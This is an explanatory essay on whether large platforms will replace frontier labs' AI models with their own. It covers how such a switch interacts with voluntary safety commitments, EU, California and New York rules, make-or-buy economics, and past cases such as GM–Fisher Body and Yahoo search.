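# Will large platforms replace frontier labs' AI models with their own, and what would happen to safety commitments?

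## Labs, platforms and the safety promises between them

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a company whose main business is developing the most capable AI models. A platform is a company that reaches users or business customers through its own products, devices or cloud, and can offer AI models there. Examples are Microsoft, with Office and Windows; Apple, with the iPhone; and Amazon, with its cloud business and Alexa speakers. For several years, platforms have bought access to models they could not or did not want to build, and labs have received customers, computing capacity and investment in return. Google fills both roles, since it trains the Gemini models and offers them through its own search engine, phone software and cloud.

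Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all train some models themselves (in-house models), so for each product they can use their own model or buy one from a lab. This make-or-buy decision involves price and dependence on a supplier, as it does for most inputs, but for AI models it also affects safety. Most existing safety promises and rules apply to the company that trained a model, and much less to the company whose product uses it. If a platform replaces a lab's model with its own, users may not notice, but a different company will have tested the model against a different policy and approved its release.

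### From training to use

A developer first trains a model by feeding text and other data through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing them until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The total arithmetic used in training is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, the developer's staff can test, change or abandon the unfinished model, while outsiders have little influence. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's February 2026 policy on dangerous capabilities, schedules a first round of tests at four points: during the main training run, after it, after the later fine-tuning, and before deployment. A firm that buys a finished model has no part in the first three.

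The developer then decides whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. A lab that sells to platforms can run the model on its own servers and let the platform's software send it requests through a programming interface (an API). It can also sell through a cloud marketplace such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where the cloud company hosts the model and deals with the customers. A lab that runs its own API can filter requests, look for abuse, close a customer's account and retire an old model. On a marketplace, the host does some of that work, and how much the lab still sees depends on the contract. The buyer can also test the model, but only by sending it prompts and reading its answers.

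Next the platform builds the model into a product. Its engineers write standing instructions, connect tools such as email or a web browser, add their own filters and choose which users get the feature. Much of the practical risk arises here, because a model is more dangerous when it has access to someone's files than when it can only answer questions. Microsoft (2023) promised in July of that year to test high-risk systems with red teams (people who attack a system to find its failures) from outside the product group. Many products also contain a model router, software that sends each request to one of several models, often based on cost and difficulty. A router lets the platform move traffic from one supplier to another, or to an in-house model, without any visible change in the product.

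Once people use the product, the platform usually knows the most about how the model is being used. It knows who the user is and what the product did with the model's answer, while a lab that provides its model through an interface sees little beyond the requests that reach its servers. Either company can stop the service, the lab by ending access and the platform by removing the feature. Under an ordinary licence, a model therefore reaches the public only when both companies agree, while an in-house model needs only the platform's agreement.

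### What a platform can buy

A platform has the least control over a lab's model when it only has access through the lab, because it holds no copy and the lab can cut it off. If the platform licenses the weights, it gets a copy, and the lab must rely on the contract terms to limit how the model is used. A platform can also train another firm's model further on its own data. Some labs allow limited fine-tuning through their interfaces, but the simplest starting point is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A platform that trains its own model from scratch does not need another firm to supply one.

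| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can cut the model off | Who decides what it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the lab's interface | The lab | The lab or the platform | The lab; the platform can add filters |
| Access through a cloud marketplace | The cloud company, as host | Lab, host or platform, as their contracts allow | The lab; host and platform can add filters |
| Licence to the weights | The platform | The platform; the lab only by enforcing the contract | The lab at first, then the platform if it may fine-tune |
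| Adapted open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | The platform, in its own product only | The original developer at first, then the platform |
| Model trained from scratch | The platform | The platform | The platform |

A contract can make it unclear which of these rows applies. For example, a platform might pay a lab to train a custom model and then sell it under the platform's own brand. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models defines the "provider" under European law as the firm that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of firm A marketing a model that firm B built for it, which makes firm A the provider. Hosting another firm's model does not by itself make a platform the provider.

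### Promises without a law behind them

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company makes publicly and that no law requires. In July 2023 the White House announced eight of them. The signatories promised to test models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems. Sixteen companies eventually signed, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the best available at the time, and they set no compute threshold.

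Microsoft's duties under its own version of the commitments depended on who trained the model. For OpenAI models sold through Azure, Microsoft promised to refer customers to the red-team results that OpenAI makes available. For highly capable models that it might train itself in future, it promised to write a safety plan before training began and to have independent outside testers check for dangerous capabilities, among other things, before release. Replacing OpenAI's models with its own would therefore give Microsoft more formal duties. It is less clear whether this would improve safety, since OpenAI had signed the same commitments and was already supposed to be doing the equivalent work.

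The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Apple. The text is reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. It repeats the substance of the White House list and adds a stronger commitment, which required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explains how it will keep its models below them, and promises not to develop or deploy a model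 if it cannot keep it below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that such policies also specify when models are tested, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

The commitments apply to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The frontier has moved a long way since May 2024, so a model that would have counted then can now fall outside the definition without being any safer. A platform that trains a cheaper model some months behind the leaders has promised nothing about it under this text, and Microsoft notes that it optimizes many of its models for speed and efficiency instead of advanced capability. Excluding weaker models is defensible because they usually pose less of a severe risk. The text also lets companies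 revise their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

### The European rules and the one-third test

In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. The Act covers any firm that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the firm is based. As a guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model should not be classified that way.

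All providers must document their models, give firms that build on them enough information to understand the models' limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they carry systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties still apply if a platform uses an in-house model only in its own app, because integrating a model into an app counts as placing it on the market.

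The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Apple and Meta are not listed, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported Meta's refusal in July 2025. A firm that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, should expect more scrutiny.

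The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel for firms that build on other companies' models to report problems. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

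Under the one-third test, a platform that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If a lab trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a platform could use up to 10²⁶ FLOP on further training without becoming the provider. That is ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. If the platform cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. So if the lab in the example kept its figure secret and the platform could not estimate it, the threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times lower.

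A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless it modifies a systemic-risk model, in which case it takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the threshold as indicative of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is what really matters. It adds that the original provider may still have duties alongside the modifier. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind the courts. Even so, Microsoft has copied the test, including its fallback, into its own framework to trigger screening of the models it fine-tunes, whether its own or another company's.

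### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon far exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they count as large frontier developers depends on how much compute they use to train a model.

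A large frontier developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it widely inside the company. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute also protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework, which gives that written policy legal force. The developer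 may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's version is nearly a copy, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.

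Both statutes place duties on the developer that trained the model. A lab that licenses a frontier model to a platform has "deployed" it and must provide the report. The platform that offers the model to users has no duties under these provisions unless it is also a frontier developer. If the platform then switches those users to an in-house model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, no one has to provide a report on that model. If the new model is above the threshold, the platform becomes a regulated developer.

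The rules are less clear for a platform that adapts a lab's model. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model, so a platform could inherit the lab's total after even light changes. However, the definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that the person has used. On that narrower reading, which seems the better one, a platform that only lightly fine-tunes a lab's model is not a frontier developer. Neither state has an equivalent of the European one-third test.

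### Spread, dilution and transfer of control

The fair way to judge how a platform's own model affects safety is to compare it with the licensed model it replaces. Three effects are possible, and evidence could count against each.

Spread means that more firms adopt safety practices. On this view, a platform that starts to train capable models takes on the labs' work of writing a safety framework, testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results. It would count against the claim if platforms released in-house models without doing this work, or if they had already made the same promises as customers, since building a model would then have added no new commitments. Microsoft signed both sets of voluntary commitments while OpenAI was supplying its leading models, so its signatures are weak evidence of spread. How it handles the models it trains itself is better evidence.

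Dilution means that safety commitments cover less or require less. They cover less when traffic moves from a model above a commitment's threshold to one below it, and they require less when the platform's framework has weaker tests than the lab's did. The claim that dilution weakens safety fails if the platform holds its smaller models to the lab's standard anyway, or if those models are so limited that the missing tests would have found nothing. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether dilution has occurred, because companies do not always publish training compute.

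Transfer of control means that release decisions move from the lab to the platform. In a weak sense, this happens whenever an in-house model replaces a licensed one. The narrower claim worth testing is that the lab had a veto it was able and willing to use, and that the platform now releases things the lab would have held back. This claim would be weakened by a contract that already let the platform release on its own terms, or by one that leaves the lab with approval rights after the platform has begun training its own models.

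The effects can also occur together. When a platform trains its first model above 10²⁶ operations, the California statute covers one more company, and the release decision moves from the supplier to the platform.

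## When it pays a platform to build its own model

Any effect on safety depends first on how much traffic platforms move to their own models, which depends largely on cost. A platform pays for a licensed model on every request, while building its own costs a lot upfront but makes each request cheaper. Building therefore suits a platform with a lot of traffic that doesn't need the best model. Economists have studied whether to make or buy an input since the 1930s, using examples such as coal and engine castings. Their theories help explain what a lab can charge and why a platform might build a model that loses money.

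### The break-even rule

Suppose that a platform's products process Q tokens a year. (A token is a word or part of one, and labs usually charge by the token.) A licensed model costs p per token, including any computing the platform pays for. The platform could run its own model for c per token if it also spent F a year on development, which covers researchers, data, training runs and testing. The in-house model handles a share s of the traffic well, and the platform keeps buying the rest. Building then saves sQ(p − c) a year and costs F, so it pays when

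s > F / (Q(p − c))

Suppose a platform processes 10¹⁵ tokens a year. It pays a frontier lab $3 per million tokens, could serve its own model for $1 per million, and would spend $0.8 billion a year on development. Moving all the traffic in-house would save $2 billion a year before development costs, so the platform breaks even when its own model handles 0.8 / 2, or 40%, of the traffic. It would save a net $400 million a year at 60% and lose $200 million a year at 30%.

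| Change to the example | Share the in-house model must handle |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Traffic doubles | 20% |
| Licence price falls from $3 to $2 | 80% |
| Licence price and serving cost both halve | 80% |
| Licence costs only 5 cents more than in-house serving | 1,600%, so building never pays |
| Development cost rises by half each year for two years | 90% |
| Platform tries its own model first on every request | 60% |

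The result depends heavily on the licence price. At $1.80, the in-house model would have to handle everything for the platform to break even, and below that the platform would lose money even then. Cheaper computing does not make building worthwhile if it lowers both prices in proportion, because the saving on each token shrinks while the development bill stays the same.

A platform would save almost nothing by building its own model if it already pays little more than computing costs for each additional request to a licensed one. This can happen if it holds a copy of the weights or has already paid a flat fee. It may still build a model, and accept early losses, if the licence will expire, because training a usable model takes time and having an alternative would strengthen its position when it negotiates again.

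Development costs may also keep rising because the labs keep improving their models. If F grows by half each year and nothing else changes, the threshold goes from 40% to 60%, then 90%, then 135%. If traffic also grows by half each year, the threshold stays at 40%. But if the gap between p and c also shrinks by 30% a year, the threshold passes 100% after three years. A platform can avoid some of this increase by not trying to match the best models. A model that summarises emails doesn't have to improve every year, as long as users keep asking for summaries.

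The basic rule assumes that the platform can tell in advance which requests its model will handle well. If the platform tries its own model on every request and sends the failures to the lab, it pays for both models on each failure. The threshold then becomes (F/Q + c) / p, which is 60% in the example.

The rule also depends on how the platform defines "well". A platform that only checks whether users complain will find a higher share than one that also checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Safety testing also adds to F. In the example, spending an extra $80 million a year on it raises the threshold by four percentage points, which is noticeable but would rarely change the platform's decision.

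F is easy to underestimate. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, repeats a story from the scientist Michael Polanyi about a machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. It went a whole year without producing a flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. Williamson attributes the difference to know-how that comes with the people who do the work. A platform that buys the same chips as a lab could still lack the know-how to build a comparable model.

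### Building part and buying the rest

Most firms that make an input can still buy some of it. *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler, 1951) gives the example of a carmaker that casts some of its own engine parts, up to the point where its costs start to rise, and buys the rest. A model router makes this unusually easy for AI. The platform can start by sending 5% of traffic to its own model, compare the results, and reverse the change the same day.

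A router lets a platform cheaply use its own model for part of its traffic, but the platform still has to pay all of F to have one. It can choose how good a model to aim for. In the example, each extra percentage point of traffic moved to its own model saves $20 million a year, so the platform should keep improving the model until the next point costs more than that. Routine requests move first and cost little to move, while the hardest may need a model as good as the lab's best. Partial integration (making some of the input and buying the rest) can therefore be stable, as well as a step towards full replacement.

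The lab may respond by charging more for the traffic it keeps, for instance by withdrawing a volume discount. If the in-house model takes 60% of the traffic and the lab's price for the other 40% rises by 50 cents per million tokens, the platform pays an extra $200 million a year, which cancels half of its gain from using the in-house model.

Product data helps the platform most on routine requests. The platform can see whether a user accepted, rewrote or deleted a suggested sentence, and it can learn from the router's records where the smaller model failed. Training on this data can raise s without raising F by much. A lab sees a wider variety of requests but seldom gets this feedback. But privacy promises may stop a platform from training on customers' files, and a licence may forbid it to train a competing model on the lab's outputs.

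### What a lab can charge

Stigler's main argument favours buying. Some stages of production get cheaper per unit as output grows, but a single manufacturer may be too small to benefit. Once the industry is large enough, a specialist can take over that stage for everyone. Training a model is an extreme case, because the developer pays for it once and can then serve any number of customers. If a lab with the same costs served ten platforms as large as the one in the example, development would cost it 8 cents per million tokens, compared with 80 cents for the platform alone.

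But Stigler points out that a specialist cannot charge more than the input would cost its customers to make. For a platform whose model could handle 60% of its traffic, this ceiling is c + F/(sQ), or about $2.33 per million tokens. A lab charging $3 should expect to cut its price or lose the traffic, so a believable plan to build can save a platform money even if it never launches the model. Stigler also describes how German steel companies and other large coal users bought their own mines to escape a coal cartel's high prices.

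Stigler expected growing industries to rely more on specialists and declining ones to take work back in-house. Early textile mills, for example, built their own machines but later left this to machinery firms. His limited statistics point the same way. Among the American manufacturing companies in his sources, the share with plants at successive stages of production fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. Elberfeld's *Market size and vertical integration* (2002) confirmed the prediction in a formal model, provided that firms compete and can enter the market freely. Frontier models fit that condition poorly because few companies can afford to train one.

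A high licence price can also hurt both companies. If a lab and a platform each face little competition, the lab adds a markup and the platform adds another on top. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces the idea to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed separate monopolies in copper and zinc, the metals that make brass. Suppose an AI feature costs $1 per unit to supply, and demand falls evenly from 8 million units at a price of $1 to none at $9. A company that owned both the model and the platform would charge $5, sell 4 million units and earn $16 million. If the two are separate and the lab sets its price first, the lab charges the platform $5 per unit and the platform charges users $7. Sales fall to 2 million units, and the lab earns $8 million and the platform $4 million.

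Vertical integration, or putting both stages under one owner, would recover the lost $4 million. So would a contract in which the supplier sells at cost and collects a fixed fee, as Kwoka and Slade (2020) note in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*. In the example, any fee between $8 million and $12 million leaves both companies better off. Kwoka and Slade add that integration brings no such gain if suppliers compete, since there is then no supplier's markup to remove. They also note that the gain is smaller if the buyer can switch to other inputs, which a router lets a platform do.

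Kwoka and Slade also separate real savings from changes in price. If the lab in the main example can also serve a million tokens for $1, the other $2 of its price is margin. Moving the traffic in-house then saves no computing and adds the cost of developing a second model. The two companies together would gain more from a lower licence price, so if the platform still builds its own model, it is probably because they could not agree on a lower price or the platform did not trust it to last.

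### Contracts and hold-up

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A firm keeps adding activities until organising one more would cost as much as buying it on the market. Coase thought long contracts were especially awkward for services, because the buyer does not yet know exactly what it will want. For example, a platform's five-year contract for a lab's "best model" may not specify whether it covers a new kind of agent, or what happens to the price if computing costs collapse.

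Coase also observed that governments often treat a purchase differently from the same activity inside a firm, which can push firms to do more themselves. California's rules have a mild effect of this kind because they require a safety report for a licensed frontier model but not for a smaller in-house one. But the paperwork costs little compared with training a model, so it is unlikely to drive many decisions.

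Oliver Williamson's *The Vertical Integration of Production* (1971) explains when contracts break down, using the case of a complex product that needs regular redesign. Under a long contract, the buyer and supplier cannot foresee the changes, so they have to bargain over each revision. Short contracts are more flexible, but a supplier will hesitate to invest in special equipment without a promise of future orders. The first supplier also learns things that its rivals do not know, which puts them at a disadvantage when they bid for later contracts.

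The case for building a model depends heavily on whether the platform or the lab has made investments that are useful only with the other. Many labs may compete for a platform's first contract, but once the platform has rewritten its software around one lab's model, only that lab is a convenient supplier at renewal. The lab can use this dependence to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. The usual example, though disputed, is General Motors and the car-body maker Fisher Body. The lab also takes a risk if it customises a model for one platform, because it may have no other buyer for it.

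A platform is much less exposed to hold-up when it has rival suppliers. Williamson observed in 1979 that standard goods carry few such hazards because buyers and sellers can both go elsewhere. Suppose moving to an equally good model would cost the example platform $50 million in new software and tests. Over a one-year contract, its current lab could charge about 5 cents per million tokens more than the rival before switching would save the platform money. That premium is far too small to justify spending $0.8 billion to develop a model. If no rival is good enough, the lab can charge up to what it would cost the platform to build its own model, which was $2.33 per million tokens in the earlier example.

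The platform can also choose how much to depend on a lab. Williamson notes in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that a buyer can redesign a product to need fewer specialised assets, usually at some loss of performance. For example, a product that runs on any of four models will not get the best out of each. But the same software that lets a platform switch to its own model also lets it switch to another lab's, which weakens one of the main reasons for building its own.

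The lecture also explains why large firms do not make everything themselves. A parent company cannot commit to leaving a division alone except when stepping in would help, partly because it controls the accounts and can shift profits between divisions. An in-house model team with one guaranteed customer faces less pressure than a lab that must win contracts, and the platform's internal prices may make its model look cheaper than it is.

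Williamson reports that economists had run over 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006, with broadly supportive results. That is a good record, but he is describing his own theory, and a correlation between specialised investment and integration does not prove that integrating saved money. His 1979 paper quotes the economist Stanley Fischer's complaint that suitably chosen transaction costs can rationalise almost anything. For AI models, hold-up is most convincing as a motive when a platform has a specific tie to one lab, such as an exclusive contract or a product that works only with that lab's model.

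### Who should own the model

Ownership matters most for decisions that a contract does not cover. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines it as the right to make every decision about an asset that the contract has not given to someone else. In the paper's example, a publisher wants a second printing that its contract does not mention, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to run it. Likewise, if a licence does not specify whether a platform may put a model into a children's toy, the lab that holds the weights can refuse. A platform that owns the model makes that decision itself, along with any safety decisions that no contract covers.

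Grossman and Hart object that Williamson's argument does not explain why a self-interested supplier should become less self-interested as an employee. In their theory, ownership changes who has a reason to invest. The owner expects a larger share of future gains and so invests more, while the party that gives up control invests less. Buying a supplier makes sense only if the gain from the buyer's extra investment is larger than the loss from the supplier's reduced investment. A platform that took over a lab could therefore damage the research it wanted. Training a separate model avoids this harm, but it means doing much of the work twice.

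*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a skill that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef then expects a third of the gain, or 80, which is less than the skill costs to learn, and so doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects 120, and learns the skill. A platform is in the tycoon's position when it is the only one that can use a model. It should own the model, because anyone who improves it will need the platform's cooperation anyway.

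A general-purpose frontier model is different because many platforms can use it and none of them is indispensable. Much of its value comes from the lab's continuing research, which is a reason for the lab to own it. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless without each other should have one owner. A model and a product may come close to this if the model is trained closely around the product's private data, but not if the platform can swap the model within a day.

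Owning the model gives a platform finer control over the people who work on it. An owner can replace one team, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole lab. This control is weaker in AI than in a factory, because a researcher who can get computing power elsewhere doesn't need the platform's. Grossman and Hart describe insurance agents who own their client lists and can take them to another insurer. A platform that keeps its usage records has a similar asset, which a lab cannot take away when a licence ends. A financial stake in a lab is no substitute for owning the model. Hart and Moore distinguish a claim on another firm's profits, which a contract can provide, from control over its assets.

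### Where the predictions conflict

Under Stigler's theory, growing demand favours specialists, while under the break-even rule it favours in-house models. The two are compatible because the effect depends on whose demand is growing. If hundreds of companies each need a little more AI, they should buy it from a specialist. But if one platform becomes large enough to spread the development cost over its own traffic, the specialist loses most of its advantage.

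Rapid technical change can also favor either building or buying. Williamson argued in his 1971 paper that it is a reason to integrate, because contracts cannot keep up. But a platform that buys on short contracts can switch to whichever model is best next year, while one that has built its own has a reason to keep using it after it falls behind. When several suppliers are competitive, rapid change probably favors buying.

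Together, the theories suggest that platforms should buy general frontier models and build smaller ones for routine, high-volume work. They also suggest that a platform has little reason to replace a frontier model completely unless it has enormous traffic or cannot get acceptable terms from any lab.

### Signs that favour building or buying

A platform is more likely to build its own model when its licence bill is growing quickly and the lab charges by the token with no large discount for volume. Building is also more likely if the platform handles a steady stream of short, similar requests, or if its licence is about to expire or bars it from using other labs. The platform's own behaviour is stronger evidence than these conditions. A company that expects its model to be worth the cost will make it the default in a busy product and fund regular successors. A single release is little evidence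 that the company is willing to spend F every year.

Buying looks better when labs cut their prices faster than in-house serving costs fall, or when a platform offers models from several labs in the same product. It also looks better while the platform pays a flat fee for a lab's models. Another reason to buy is a router that sends a growing share of requests to licensed models, which suggests that the in-house model is becoming less able to meet users' needs.

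Chip purchases are ambiguous evidence that a platform plans to switch to its own model, because it can also use the chips to run licensed models. Announcements are weak evidence because they can help the platform bargain with its supplier. If a platform unveils a model shortly before its licence for a lab's model is due for renewal, gets a lower price and then gives its own model hardly any traffic, it has probably already got most of what it wanted.

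## Earlier cases of buyers replacing a key supplier

General Motors, Yahoo and Apple all depended on another company for an important part of their products and later took that part in-house, though Yahoo afterwards went back to buying. Under the break-even rule, this choice depends mainly on cost, but price was clearly the main complaint in only one of the cases below, Apple's dispute with Qualcomm. More often, the buyer wanted something its supplier would not or could not provide, such as a missing feature or enough output.

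### General Motors and Fisher Body

In November 1917 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy nearly all the car bodies Fisher Body made, at cost plus 17.6%. Two years later GM paid $27.6 million for 60% of the company and signed a ten-year contract for closed bodies, which had a roof and windows and were starting to replace open ones. GM bought the remaining 40% in 1926.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian made this the standard example of hold-up in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). They argued that Fisher would not invest in specialised equipment without a guaranteed buyer, so GM promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. To protect GM, the contract fixed the markup, barred Fisher from charging GM more than other customers and sent price disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected.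 GM came to think it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's. Klein later added that Fisher deliberately used too much labour. Under the cost-plus formula, an extra $100 spent on wages or freight would have earned Fisher $17.60.

*The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) found that the eight body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were all near GM factories. GM paid for the one in Tarrytown, New York, and Coase thought it had probably paid for many of the others. He found no evidence of wasteful production. He also thought it absurd that the Fisher brothers would cheat GM while they held some of its most senior posts. The one real dispute about location came in late 1925, when GM wanted a new plant in Flint and Fisher preferred to expand in Detroit, where it also served other carmakers.

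Klein (2000), in *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, replied that the contract had worked well for more than five years and had then broken down over the investment in Flint. By 2007 he argued for an earlier hold-up, in 1922, according to *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), a blog post about his later paper. Fisher built two plants beside GM's that year, which counts against that date. Klein's side could answer that GM had to pay for such plants only because Fisher would not. But Coase had learned from manufacturers in the 1930s that customers normally paid for equipment that only they could use.

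Coase has the stronger argument. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) strongly supports him by pointing out that the voting trust limiting GM's power over Fisher expired in October 1924. From then on, GM could have used its 60% stake to stop any abuse without buying another share. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) also found that the two companies had a relationship based on trust before the merger.

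Freeland argues that GM bought the rest of Fisher mainly to keep the six Fisher brothers, who knew the business. GM also needed more car bodies and closer control of their design. Chevrolet, its biggest division, lost sales in 1925 because Fisher could not supply enough bodies, and Fisher was meanwhile expanding a plant to serve Chrysler. GM had also begun to redesign its cars every year, so it wanted its own engineers to coordinate the body with the chassis. It paid $136 million in its own stock for the remaining Fisher shares, which had a market value of $92.3 million.

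There is no sign that quality fell. GM's output rose by a third from 1925 to 1926, and its profits after tax rose by more than 60%. Its rivals did worse because they lost their supplier and had to buy body plants of their own. Hudson's profits fell from $21.4 million to $5.4 million over the same period, largely because of this and the cost of new models.

GM did eventually suffer a hold-up, but by its own employees. The Fisher brothers had kept the body division separate, and GM's other managers never learned to run it. In 1934 the brothers threatened to leave together unless they received options on GM stock. Executives of GM and its largest shareholder, Du Pont, gave them options on 100,000 of their own shares. By then GM could not easily go back to buying bodies, because the large independent makers of closed bodies had almost disappeared.

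### Yahoo's search engines

Yahoo bought its search results from Inktomi until 2000, when it switched to Google. Lynch reported in *Yahoo drops Inktomi search engine for Google* that Google could search 512 million pages, compared with about 110 million for Inktomi. Yahoo's users still saw a Yahoo page. Yahoo relied mainly on another supplier, Overture, for its search advertisements.

Yahoo's deal with Google helped build up a competitor. Much of Google's share of searches came from its deals with Yahoo and AOL, according to eWeek's *Yahoo confirms planned search switch*, and Yahoo hoped that a bigger share of its own would lift its results. Yahoo bought Inktomi in March 2003 for about $289.6 million and completed its purchase of Overture that October, as its *Form 10-K* (2004) records. The two companies cost more than $2 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Yahoo Dropping Google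 Search*, but most of that went on Overture's advertising business.

Yahoo began rolling out its own search engine on 18 February 2004, after using Google's for about three and a half years. Search quality seems not to have fallen. Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history* describes the results as impressive for the time and notes that Yahoo indexed up to 500 kilobytes of each page, compared with Google's 101. Yahoo continued to use Google for image search.

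Yahoo's purchases also pushed Microsoft to build its own search engine. MSN Search relied on both Inktomi and Overture, which now belonged to a competitor. Microsoft acknowledged in June 2003 that it planned its own engine and launched it in February 2005, according to Directions on Microsoft (2009). At that point Google had about 47% of American searches, Yahoo 22% and MSN 13%.

Yahoo's search engine was good at launch, but Yahoo failed to keep up. In 2008 it agreed to use Google for some of its advertising, but the companies dropped the plan when the US Department of Justice said it would sue to block it. In July 2009 Yahoo turned to Microsoft instead and announced a ten-year deal. Microsoft's Bing would provide Yahoo's results, and Yahoo would keep 88% of the revenue from searches on its own sites for the first five years (Microsoft, 2009). Yahoo expected to gain about $500 million a year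 in operating income and save another $200 million a year in capital spending.

The Department of Justice approved this deal because it expected a larger search engine to be a better one. Microsoft could use Yahoo's queries as well as its own to train its algorithms faster, especially for rare searches, and to test more changes. So besides the cost of running a search engine, Yahoo had the problem that Google had more users to learn from, and the gap was likely to grow.

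Moving to Microsoft was slow and did not solve Yahoo's problems. In the last quarter of 2011, Yahoo was still spending $48 million on search operations, which Microsoft reimbursed. Yahoo complained that Microsoft's advertisements earned too little, but Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Search Revenue Disaster* notes that Yahoo's search revenue had been falling since 2008. Yahoo also had little chance of restarting its own search engine. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to Yahoo's core search technology and planned to hire 400 of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft-Yahoo deal contains some cash payments, escape clauses* (2009).

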